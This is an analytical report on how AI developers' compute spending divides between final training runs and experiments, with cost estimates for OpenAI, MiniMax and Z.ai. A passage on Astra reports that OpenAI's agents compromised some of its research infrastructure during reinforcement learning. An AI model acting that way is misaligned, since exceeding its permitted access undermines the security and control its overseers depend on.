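# Research compute and final training runs at AI developers: how the spending divides, and what a thief of model weights avoids paying

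## What a final training run is, and what other computing goes into a model

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. To train it, the developer starts with random weights, has the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve its predictions. For a large model, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. "The cost of training a model" usually means the cost of the final training run, the one that produces the finished weights. Before that run, the developer also pays for experiments to decide how to do it, practice runs, failed runs and training text generated by other models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examined three companies and found that most of the money went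 to this other work.

The amount of other work affects how much a newcomer must spend to build a comparable model and how much a theft is worth. A model's weights are stored in files, which contain everything that training did to the model. Beam, which the company Reflection released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion weights according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), or about 500 gigabytes at one byte each. Someone who copies a model's weights, knows its architecture (how the weights fit together) and has enough chips to run it can use it or train it further without repeating the final run or the search that came before it.

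### From the first experiments to the released model

SmolLM3 is a convenient example because its developer, Hugging Face, described the work step by step in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). Hugging Face is a company that hosts and trains open models, and SmolLM3 is a small one, with 3 billion weights (also called parameters). The team began with the existing design of Meta's Llama models and asked which changes would improve it.

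Reasoning alone rarely settles such questions, so the team ran ablations, which are short training runs that change one ingredient and keep everything else the same. The standard ablation trained a model of about 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is roughly 300 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip used for one hour), or about $600 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. For some questions the team trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the 11 trillion used in the final run. Ablations for very large models need a smaller model as a stand-in, so the developers of Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, ran some of theirs on a model with 3 billion.

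Small training runs can give misleading results. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts at small scale is safe to reject, but a change that helps needs a longer test on a model closer to the final one. This shifts the computing used in a search for improvements towards the few largest experiments. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. About 13% of the runs used 89% of the computing, while the 42% that took less than one GPU-day each used almost none.

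In a scaling experiment, the developer trains a series of models of increasing size, fits a curve that relates size and data to the model's error, and uses the curve to predict how a large run will perform. Varying several quantities at once requires many more runs. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) used more than 450 runs to fit a law with three variables, though the models were small enough that the whole project took only about 3,000 GPU-hours by the paper's own estimate. Before committing a whole cluster, a developer may also make derisking runs to find problems while they are still cheap to fix.

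Preparing data also takes computing, because models now write and filter so much of it. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that generating synthetic data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, took about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with AMD chips. The paper lists these hours separately from the project's Nvidia hours because the two kinds of chip do different amounts of computation in an hour.

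Pretraining, the long pass over trillions of tokens, comes next, and it can still go wrong. Hugging Face restarted SmolLM3 after 1 trillion tokens because of an unexpected problem at full scale. Most failures are smaller. In the Moshi project, 1,472 runs failed, and only four of them had used more than a GPU-year. Debugging and failed runs together still took almost 14% of the project's computing.

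A pretrained model needs further training before it becomes a product. Many developers add a mid-training stage on more specialised data. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* explains that this stage of the model's training included 100 billion more tokens to extend the length of text it can handle from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000. Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

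Post-training used to account for a small share of a model's computation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) guessed in *Training Compute Thresholds* that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 1% as much computation as its pretraining. Reinforcement learning takes far more, because the model has to generate every attempt before it can learn from it. Generating attempts took 87% of the energy used in the post-training specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model. Reflection ran reinforcement learning on Beam for four weeks with 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips and generated more than 100 million attempts. If all the chips ran throughout, the run used about 7 million GPU-hours.

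Each added stage also needs its own experiments. In the Olmo 3 project, experiments and failed runs took 68.5% of the GPU-hours spent on pretraining and over 90% in every later stage, where the final runs are short and there are many methods to try. Experiments also continue after the model is finished, and the developer pays for them even though the model does not depend on them. About 11% of the computing for Moshi went to safety analyses and to ablations that Kyutai ran to check its design choices, write its paper and prepare the release.

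### Where the final run begins and ends

The research institute Epoch AI defines the final training run as the one that directly produced the released version, excluding derisking runs. Denain and Wu, who wrote for Epoch, include post-training. The final run therefore covers pretraining, mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, including the attempts the model generates during reinforcement learning. Other R&D compute includes those derisking runs, ablations, scaling experiments, synthetic data, abandoned runs and unreleased models. Compute used to serve customers falls into neither category.

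Restarts are hard to classify. Hugging Face discarded a trillion tokens' worth of training on SmolLM3 and started again. The discarded training contributed nothing to the released weights, so it falls outside the final run, though an invoice for the cluster would not separate the two.

Synthetic data is the more consequential borderline case. Regulators treat it differently from Epoch AI because they want to know how capable a model is likely to be, not what it cost. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) count the computing used to generate synthetic training data that is not publicly available, including discarded samples, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100. The guidelines exclude exploratory research, failed data experiments, model evaluations and the training of a "teacher" model whose outputs the new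 model learns from. In earlier work for the EU's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower test that would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. That would include attempts in reinforcement learning, but not the generation of a synthetic dataset that another model could train on equally well.

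*California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier AI, counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. None of these rules counts ablations or failed runs. A developer's declared training compute can therefore be accurate without showing what the model cost to develop.

### Final-run share and development multiple

Let F be the cost of final training runs and R the cost of all R&D compute in the matching period, final runs included. The final-run share is

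s = F / R

and the development multiple is its inverse,

m = R / F.

If F is $100 million and R is $500 million, the share F/R is 20% and the multiple m = R/F is 5. The search cost the other $400 million, or four times F. In general the search costs (m − 1) × F, so a multiple of 5 means four dollars of search for each dollar of final run, not five as it is easy to assume.

R can cover a whole company or a single project, and the two give different multiples. Suppose the company in the example released two models, each with a final run of $50 million. It spent $150 million on each model's own experiments, restarts and final run, and the remaining $200 million on basic research and models it never released. The company-wide multiple is 5, and the project multiple for each model is 3. The company-wide multiple describes what it takes to keep the company producing models, while the project multiple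 describes what it took to produce one of them, given everything the company already knew.

The multiple (total computing divided by final training computing) can vary a great deal even within a project. Final training accounted for less than 4% of Moshi's computing, so the multiple for the whole project was above 25. López-Rauhut and colleagues found a multiple of about 6.5 for Moshi's fairly conventional text model and around 40 for its main speech model. They attribute the difference to novelty. That seems right, because the text model needed little more than tuning, whereas nobody had built a speech model of that kind before and Kyutai had to find out what would work.

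### From operations to dollars

Developers seldom publish what a final run cost. Outsiders can often estimate how much arithmetic it took, in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a standard language model the usual approximation is six operations per parameter per training token. Denain and Wu then convert operations into money:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

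The bracket is the number of useful operations one chip performs in an hour, so dividing the run's total operations by it gives GPU-hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP might use H100s, which have a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second when working with 16-bit numbers. At 25% utilisation, each chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 useful operations an hour. The run therefore needs about 11 million GPU-hours, which cost about $22 million at $2 an hour.

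Post-training has grown so much that, for Beam, reinforcement learning probably took more chip time than pretraining. Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, with only 23.4 billion of its parameters active on any one token. By the same arithmetic, that required roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or under 4 million H100-hours at the rate just used, and it should be fewer hours on the faster GB300. Reinforcement learning took up to 7 million GB300-hours.

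Utilisation is the least certain term in the formula. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as the tokens processed per second, times the operations each token requires, divided by the chip's peak speed. Hugging Face's ablation model processed 42,000 tokens a second on each chip. At 6 billion or more operations per token, that is at least 2.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a quarter of the H100's peak or a little more. The rest of the capacity is lost while the chip waits for data from memory or other chips, or is used for work that does not count as useful, such as recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

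The figure varies by stage as well as by developer. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, gives an average of about 21% for a 23-day phase on up to 512 chips, and about 8% for mid-training. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. They assume much less for reinforcement learning, though the range is 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix.

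The price of chip time is also uncertain. Epoch AI uses about $2 as the general rate for an H100-hour, and Denain and Wu use a range of $1.50 to $3. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's published price for the newer and faster B200, which is $14.208 an hour. A developer renting thousands of chips for a year presumably pays much less than Amazon's published price, but the $2 rate is still an assumption about the market. The run of 10^25 FLOP costs $12 million at the favourable ends of Denain and Wu's two ranges (35% utilisation and $1.50 an hour) and $56 million at the unfavourable ends.

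Halving utilisation doubles the cost of the same computation. At 12.5% utilisation, the example run needs about 22 million GPU-hours and costs about $45 million. An error in the assumed utilisation also changes F's estimated share of R, because F comes from the formula while R usually comes from a company's accounts. If R is $500 million and an estimator puts F at $100 million, the share is 20%. If the true utilisation was half what the estimator assumed, F was $200 million, the share was 40% and the multiple was 2.5 instead of 5.

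A final run's share of spending also differs from its share of computation because of utilisation. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does, since chips sit idle between jobs, after crashes and during debugging. If the $400 million of search in the earlier example ran at half the utilisation of the $100 million final run, it would perform only twice as many operations. The final run would then account for 20% of the money but a third of the FLOP. Because an inefficient experiment costs more per operation, the search looks larger when measured in dollars or GPU-hours than in FLOP. Morrison and colleagues infer the opposite, that counting operations would widen the gap between development and final runs, but this is inconsistent with the arithmetic.

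## OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and since

OpenAI does not publish the cost of its final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that they made up 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, a development multiple of about 10. It took total spending from press reports and worked out the cost of the final runs from outside evidence. Denain and Wu later compared this share with figures for two Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai. The calculation is worth redoing because some of its inputs are much firmer than others.

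### What OpenAI spent on computing in 2024

The Information and The New York Times described documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024. For 2024, the documents listed spending of $3 billion on training models, $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion on research compute, amortised over "multiple years". OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so these payments to cloud companies cover nearly all the computing it used.

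Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years of accounts. A company that spends $2 billion on something with a two-year life records $1 billion in each year. Epoch assumes a two-year schedule, treats the $1 billion as half of what OpenAI spent on research compute, and so estimates $2 billion. Adding the $3 billion for training makes R about $5 billion. Epoch admits that the meaning of the amortisation is unclear, and it is an odd way to account for rented chips, because a company uses up the rental as it pays for it. The $2 billion estimate would also be too high if part of the 2024 charge came from spending in 2023.

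Epoch combines training and research because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company distinguishes them. Epoch estimates that final runs account for only about a sixth of the $3 billion.

The investor documents date from before the end of 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch checks the total against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its widely reported losses, which together imply spending well above $4 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, by the journalist Zitron, now provides a better check, reporting from audited accounts that OpenAI's research and development expenses in 2024 were $7.81 billion. That figure also covers researchers' pay, and it is easily large enough to include the $3 billion and $1 billion in the investor documents. It does not show how long the amortisation schedule was, because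 audited accounts would also record only one year's portion of an amortised cost.

### What the final runs cost

Because models usually come out some months after training, Epoch matched OpenAI's 2024 spending with models the company released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. The main ones were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and the o-series, a line of reasoning models that included o1 and an early version of o3. The one-quarter lag is approximate. Some of GPT-4o's training may have taken place in 2023, and any final run in late 2024 for a model released after March 2025 counts toward total spending but not toward spending on final runs.

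GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the money. Epoch had better evidence about the chips and dates of this run than about its number of operations, so it skipped the FLOP formula and multiplied directly:

cost = number of chips × days × 24 × price per GPU-hour

Epoch estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and on another group's estimate. The run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Epoch used ranges of 90 to 165 days for its length and $1.50 to $3 for the price of a GPU-hour. The upper limit on chips fits a later remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. 卜 reports in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”* that Brockman described Astra, a model from 2026, as the first that OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs.

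The cost comes to $130 million (86 million GPU-hours) using the three low values and $1.19 billion (396 million GPU-hours) using the three high values. Using the geometric mean of each range (about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 an hour), it is $392 million, close to Epoch's central figure of about $400 million.

The span from $130 million to $1.19 billion is much wider than the real uncertainty, however. Each low value is a 10th percentile, meaning that Epoch sees a one-in-ten chance that the truth is lower still. If the three quantities are independent, all of them fall that low only once in a thousand cases. Usually a low value for one is partly offset by a middling or high value for another. For quantities that multiply together, the appropriate method (if each follows a lognormal distribution) is to take the logarithm of each range's high-to-low ratio, square these, add them and take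 the square root:

√[(ln 2.5)² + (ln 1.83)² + (ln 2)²] ≈ 1.30

If the inputs vary independently, the high end of the combined range is about 3.7 times (e^1.30) the low end, compared with 9 times when all the extremes coincide. The 80% range, centred on $392 million, is then roughly $205 million to $750 million. The inputs may not be independent, because a developer with more chips can finish the same run sooner. If that happened here, the range is narrower still.

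For the other models, Epoch estimated FLOP and converted the estimates to dollars using standard assumptions about utilisation and price. The table below assumes 25% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, as in the earlier example, and uses the geometric midpoint of each range.

| Model | Epoch's range for training compute | Cost range | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $22–112 million | $50 million |
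| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | $2–22 million | $7 million |
| Sora Turbo | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | $2–225 million | $22 million |
| o-series | 1% to 30% of the base models' compute | under $1 million to $40 million | $3 million |
| Other models, mainly updates of GPT-4o | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute | under $1 million to $112 million | $5 million |

Epoch presumes that the o-series started from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the percentages cover only the extra training that turned them into reasoning models. Even at 5% utilisation, which is plausible for reinforcement learning, the o-series would cost only about $15 million. The middle values in the table add up to just under $90 million. Including GPT-4.5 raises the total to about $480 million, more than four-fifths of which is GPT-4.5. These totals are probably slightly low, because a range like Sora Turbo's extends many more dollars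 above its middle value than below it.

### How firm the 9.6% is

Dividing the $480 million for final runs by the $5 billion for all R&D compute gives a final-run share of 9.6%. The total is 10.4 times the final-run cost, so OpenAI spent a little over nine dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs. The two least certain inputs are the length of the amortisation schedule and the cost of the final runs, and the next table varies both.

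| Final runs | Amortisation of research compute | R&D compute | Final-run share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $480 million | no adjustment | $4 billion | 12% | 8.3 |
| $480 million | two years | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| $480 million | three years | $6 billion | 8% | 12.5 |
| $480 million | four years | $7 billion | 6.9% | 14.6 |
| $1 billion | two years | $5 billion | 20% | 5 |
| $1 billion | no adjustment | $4 billion | 25% | 4 |

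The final runs' share of spending depends less on amortisation than on the cost of GPT-4.5. The 80% range for that run moves the share from about 6% to 17% when everything else stays at its central value. Even with every range for every model at its high end, the final runs come to $1.7 billion at the utilisation and price used above, or 34% of $5 billion. The evidence therefore doesn't support a figure as precise as 9.6%, and it is compatible with a multiple anywhere from 5 to 15. The finding that final runs took a minority of the money is much more certain.

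The remaining $4.5 billion or so comes from subtracting one estimate from another. It covers all other R&D compute, from ablations to any large runs that OpenAI discarded, as well as idle time on rented chips and final runs for models outside Epoch's window. The investor documents don't break this down, so the 2024 estimate cannot show how much of the money went on finding the recipes for GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and how much went on unrelated work. The resulting multiple is for the whole company, and the multiple for the GPT-4.5 project could be far lower.

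### GPT-5 and the accounts for 2025

Total R&D compute can grow while the compute used for final training runs shrinks. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (Epoch AI, 2025) argues that this happened when OpenAI developed GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025. Each earlier generation of GPT had used more training compute than the one before it, but GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

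The explanation is a change in post-training. It had typically taken about 1% as much computation as pretraining, but around September 2024 the techniques behind reasoning models made additional post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer using them could get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would produce an equally capable model. The $200 million is best read as illustrative, since a footnote in the same article estimates that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than xAI's Grok 4, which cost about $500 million.

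OpenAI could have built a better model still by applying the same post-training to GPT-4.5 or something larger, but Epoch argues that this would have taken too many experiments. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run, so each test of a new reinforcement-learning method costs more. OpenAI would also have needed more post-training data, which takes time to design and collect, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding. On Epoch's account, OpenAI therefore scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as its time and research compute allowed. If this is right, the cost of experiments limited the size of the final run.

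Epoch adds that the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This evidence is weaker than the rest of the argument because the two totals cover everything OpenAI worked on, and would have risen just as much if the extra money had gone to video models or research unrelated to GPT-5. The totals do support a higher company-wide multiple, provided that OpenAI's other final runs in 2025 did not make up the difference.

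The $9 billion was a projection, based on reporting by The Information. The audited accounts for 2025, again as Zitron reports them, show research and development expenses of $19.18 billion, including pay. Of that, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion, which Zitron thinks was most likely for training models. This is probably the best available figure for R&D compute in 2025, though it leaves out any computing OpenAI rented from other cloud companies. Some of it may not have been cash, because 财联社's *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news agency, lists Microsoft computing credits among OpenAI's non-cash expenses for the year. The credits still belong in R because they buy chip time.

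The accounts as reported give no figure for final runs. If final runs had still taken 9.6% of the $10.59 billion, OpenAI would have spent about $1 billion on them in a year when its flagship model probably cost less to train than GPT-4.5 had. That is more than twice the estimate for 2024.

### Spending in 2026

Brockman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). OpenAI spent about $30 million on computing in 2017. The $50 billion covers both developing models and serving them to customers, so it is not a value for R.

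The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which draws on internal documents obtained by The Information, gives a forecast from early 2026 of $32 billion for model training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference in 2026. Training and inference together come to about $46 billion, which is reasonably close to Brockman's figure given that the numbers come from different documents. If the $32 billion corresponds to what Epoch called R&D compute, spending on R&D compute would have grown more than sixfold in two years.

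OpenAI's forecasts have substantially underestimated its spending. Older investor documents, discussed by the commentator Siegler, put training costs for 2026 at close to $10 billion, less than a third of the later forecast. That newer forecast may already be out of date. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. The Decoder's article had put expected cash burn (cash spent minus cash received) at $25 billion.

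None of these newer sources gives a separate figure for final runs. "Model training" in the forecasts presumably covers the same things as it did in 2024, when most of the money went on work other than final runs. If Astra's final run used 100,000 GPUs for a hundred days, it took 240 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $480 million, or 1.5% of the year's $32 billion training budget. The length of the run is a guess, newer chips cost more per hour than H100s, and Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs. But a run ten times as expensive would still be only 15% of the budget.

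According to 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, a short item on a Chinese financial site, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the derisking checks before a single large training run now use as much computing as training an entire model did 18 months earlier. The item's headline says instead that one run now needs as much computing as the whole of OpenAI had 18 months earlier, so the reported wording is not very reliable. If Altman meant a model of GPT-4.5's size, the checks alone would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars at 2024 prices.

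OpenAI has also published a little about how it divides chips between models. In the summer of 2026, it restricted reinforcement learning on Astra after its agents had compromised some of its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that most of the Astra-class computing for reinforcement learning between July 20 and August 6 went to runs for testing safety and security improvements. When OpenAI imposed further restrictions on August 7, the chips allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2% in a week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Those percentages imply that Astra had held only about a quarter of the chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed. The weeks were unusual and the data cover only reinforcement learning, but they show how readily research compute moves to other projects when one is cut back. This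 is a reason not to assign a company's whole R&D bill to its latest model.

### The cost of research agents

A growing part of R&D compute goes to running models rather than training them. OpenAI's researchers now delegate much of their programming and monitoring to coding agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. At the start of 2026, the median researcher made modest use of them. By mid-August, the median researcher's daily use was worth more than $600 at API prices (what outside customers pay), and daily use at the 90th percentile was worth more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents contributed 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort for each workday of human labour.

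By October the median had reached $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the top researchers' bills ran to $23,000. A fourfold rise in about two months fits the trend in the company's data described in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

These sums are still small compared with the $32 billion training forecast. If 1,000 researchers each used $2,400 a day for 250 working days, they would spend $600 million a year, or about 2% of that forecast. The true average is above the median because the heaviest users spend so much more, but OpenAI's own cost of running the agents is presumably below the API price. If spending doubled every month for three more months, it would rise from $600 million to $4.8 billion a year, although OpenAI's chip supply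 would soon limit growth at that rate.

Agents can also raise R indirectly, by helping researchers run more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest in data going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that researchers were using agents more heavily but also had much more computing available, so the agents may not be the cause. Agents could also save computing, for instance by noticing a failing run early. Either way, spending on agents that help with research adds to R without adding to F.

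OpenAI uses some of its research compute for work other than developing models. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese translation of a podcast interview with Altman, puts the computing cost of a single proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, at about $10 million. OpenAI's mathematics research as a whole used several hundred million dollars' worth of compute, about as much as the final training run of GPT-4.5. This is not R&D compute as defined here, because it was used to prove theorems and to test how far large teams of agents could go. But a company's accounts may well list it under research, and an outsider who has only the total cannot subtract it.

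## MiniMax and Z.ai: figures from two stock-market listings

For OpenAI, outsiders have to estimate both the cost of the final runs and the total R&D compute. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers published much better figures for the total. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM language models, listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange on 8 January, and MiniMax, which makes language, speech and video models, followed a day later. Companies that list there have to publish a prospectus with several years of accounts, and both companies broke down their research expenses in enough detail to show what they paid for computing. They had also published most of their models, so outsiders could estimate the final runs from the models themselves. No developer had previously published both its computing expenses and most of its models. Denain and Wu used this information to check whether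 OpenAI's share of 9.6% was unusual.

### What each company counts as research computing

MiniMax rents all the computing it uses for R&D. Its draft prospectus lists this expense as cloud services related to training, a category that covers training foundation models, experimenting with architecture, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes. MiniMax counts the cloud bill for answering customers' prompts under cost of sales instead. The training category is close to R&D compute as defined earlier, but MiniMax does not break it down by activity.

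| Period | Cloud services for training | Cloud services for inference |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $47.2 million | $4.1 million |
| 2024 | $140.6 million | $26.0 million |
| January–September 2024 | $103.1 million | $18.4 million |
| January–September 2025 | $142.4 million | $38.0 million |

Dividing compute costs between training and inference takes some judgement, because MiniMax moves chips between the two as demand changes. A company about to list has a reason to count more of the shared cost as training, because inference costs reduce its gross profit. MiniMax's gross profit for the first nine months of 2025 was only $12.5 million, and moving a tenth of the training bill into cost of sales would have eliminated it. Nothing suggests that MiniMax misallocated costs on that scale. If it did, true R&D compute was a tenth smaller and the final-run share about a ninth larger.

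Z.ai's figure is narrower. It covers fees paid to outside suppliers of computing for R&D, and Denain and Wu point out that it excludes hardware Z.ai owns or leases. They think most of the company's core training ran on outside services, but the omission matters more for 2024 than for 2025. According to the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* from Knowledge Atlas Technology, Z.ai's legal name, the company mainly leased computing equipment in 2024 and recorded the cost as capital expenditure. In 2025 it mainly bought computing as a service. Capital expenditure fell from RMB 462.3 million to RMB 74.7 million (about $64 million to $10 million at Denain and Wu's rate of 7.2 RMB to the dollar). Part of the rise in Z.ai's service fees therefore reflects a change in how it paid for computing.

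### How Denain and Wu estimated the shares

Neither prospectus covered the whole of 2025, so Denain and Wu used the latest twelve months they could. They compared each company's spending with models released one quarter later, as Epoch AI had done for OpenAI.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Spending window | October 2024–September 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
| Models released | January–December 2025 | October 2024–September 2025 |
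| Published R&D compute | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final-run share | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Development multiple | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The lag matters a good deal for Z.ai but less for MiniMax. Z.ai released its flagship GLM-4.5, with 355 billion parameters, in July 2025 and GLM-4.6 in September. Denain and Wu would have excluded both if they had counted only models released by the end of June. For MiniMax, comparing the 2025 models with spending in calendar 2025 would add roughly $10 million to the total and lower the share by about one percentage point, assuming that spending in the last quarter equaled the average of the first three.

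To find the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took the number of operations for each model from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula given earlier. They assumed that both companies trained on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. It has the same peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips, so they assumed lower utilisation than Epoch normally does. One model, MiniMax-M2, was trained with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster, so they used a peak speed about 50% higher for it. Where a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base model's training only once.

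Utilisation, price and some of the operation counts are uncertain, so Denain and Wu ran a Monte Carlo simulation with 50,000 draws. In each draw, the program picked a utilisation rate and a price per GPU-hour at random from their assumed distributions. It also picked an operation count for any model whose developer had published too little to calculate one. It then added up the cost of all the company's final runs. The median total is the central estimate, and the spread of the totals gives the uncertainty.

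Each draw uses the same utilisation and price for every model. Separate values for each model would have partly cancelled out, like the inputs for GPT-4.5, and made the total look more certain than it was. A shared price is reasonable because a company probably pays similar rates for all its chips in a given year. A shared utilisation is less clearly justified, because utilisation varies between models and between stages of training. It may make the range too wide, but that is safer than making it too narrow.

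Denain and Wu suggest that MiniMax's share may be higher because it learned from leading developers, reportedly including by distilling Anthropic's Claude, and so needed less research of its own. They don't put much weight on this because the comparison covers only three companies, with wide uncertainty about each.

### The published totals and the accounts

The $141 million for MiniMax does not match the stated window. According to MiniMax, cloud services for training cost $140.6 million in 2024, of which $103.1 million fell in the first nine months. The last quarter therefore cost $37.5 million. Adding the $142.4 million for the first nine months of 2025 gives

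R = $37.5 million + $142.4 million = $179.9 million.

The published $141 million is the figure for calendar 2024.

The error seems to be in the text, not the calculation. Denain and Wu put the video model Hailuo 02 at $18 million, or about 40% of MiniMax's final-run total, which implies a total of about $45 million. A share of 22.6% gives $41 million if R is $180 million, which is much closer to that total than the $32 million it gives if R is $141 million. The share of 22.6% and the multiple of 4.4 can therefore stand, with about $139 million going to work other than final runs. At $2 per GPU-hour, $180 million buys 90 million hours, enough to run about 10,000 chips for a year. That is about the same as the lowest estimate for GPT-4.5's final run alone.

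Z.ai's $216 million has a similar problem. In a table based on the same prospectuses, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's R&D compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. If $216 million were the total for the twelve months to June 2025, only $33 million would remain for the second half of 2024, when Z.ai's research and development expenses were about $186 million. Compute's share of those expenses would then have risen from less than a fifth to more than four-fifths within six months, which is hard to believe. Epoch's figure may also count costs such as depreciation on Z.ai's own hardware, but that could explain only part of the gap.

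A likelier explanation is that $216 million is also the figure for calendar 2024. It equals about RMB 1.56 billion, or 71% of the RMB 2.2 billion that Knowledge Atlas Technology reports for research and development that year. MiniMax spent a similar share of its R&D budget, 74%, on computing in 2024. If this explanation is right, Z.ai probably spent around $290 million on R&D compute in the stated window, with $183 million in the first half of 2025 and about half of the $216 million in the second half of 2024.

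Whether this changes the 12.3% share depends on which total Denain and Wu used. If they used the correct one, as they seem to have done for MiniMax, the share stays the same. If they used $216 million, the final runs cost about $27 million, which is 9% of $290 million, and the multiple rises from 8 to 11.

Counting Z.ai's own hardware would also lower the share, because the estimated cost of final runs covers computation on all chips, while the total leaves some chips out. The company's balance sheet puts a rough limit on the effect. Its property and equipment fell from RMB 866 million to RMB 656 million during 2025 despite RMB 75 million of capital expenditure, so it used up or disposed of about RMB 285 million ($40 million). Even if all of that were research hardware, rather than offices or servers for customers, including it would lower a share of 12.3% only to between 10% and 11%.

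### How much depends on Hailuo 02

Hailuo 02 has a large effect on the result, while most of MiniMax's other models individually have little. MiniMax did not disclose enough to estimate precisely how many operations Hailuo 02's training took, and Denain and Wu give a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million for its final run. The table below holds MiniMax's other final runs constant at about $22 million and R&D compute at $180 million.

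| Cost of Hailuo 02 | All final runs | Final-run share | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $27 million | 15% | 6.7 |
| $18 million | $40 million | 22% | 4.5 |
| $51 million | $73 million | 41% | 2.5 |

Denain and Wu defend the $18 million by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue, and that companies tend to spend more on training models that matter more commercially. This is weak support. MiniMax's accounts show that its character-chat apps, Talkie and Xingye, earned slightly more than Hailuo in the same nine months, and that about 60% of the apps' revenue came from online marketing. Such revenue depends on the audience and the advertising market, so an outsider can infer very little from it about the cost of a training run.

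As a test, Denain and Wu removed the Hailuo models from the final runs. MiniMax's share fell to 12.2%, about the same as Z.ai's central estimate, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. They describe the result as a lower bound because they removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator but left its research in the denominator, whereas a fair comparison would remove both.

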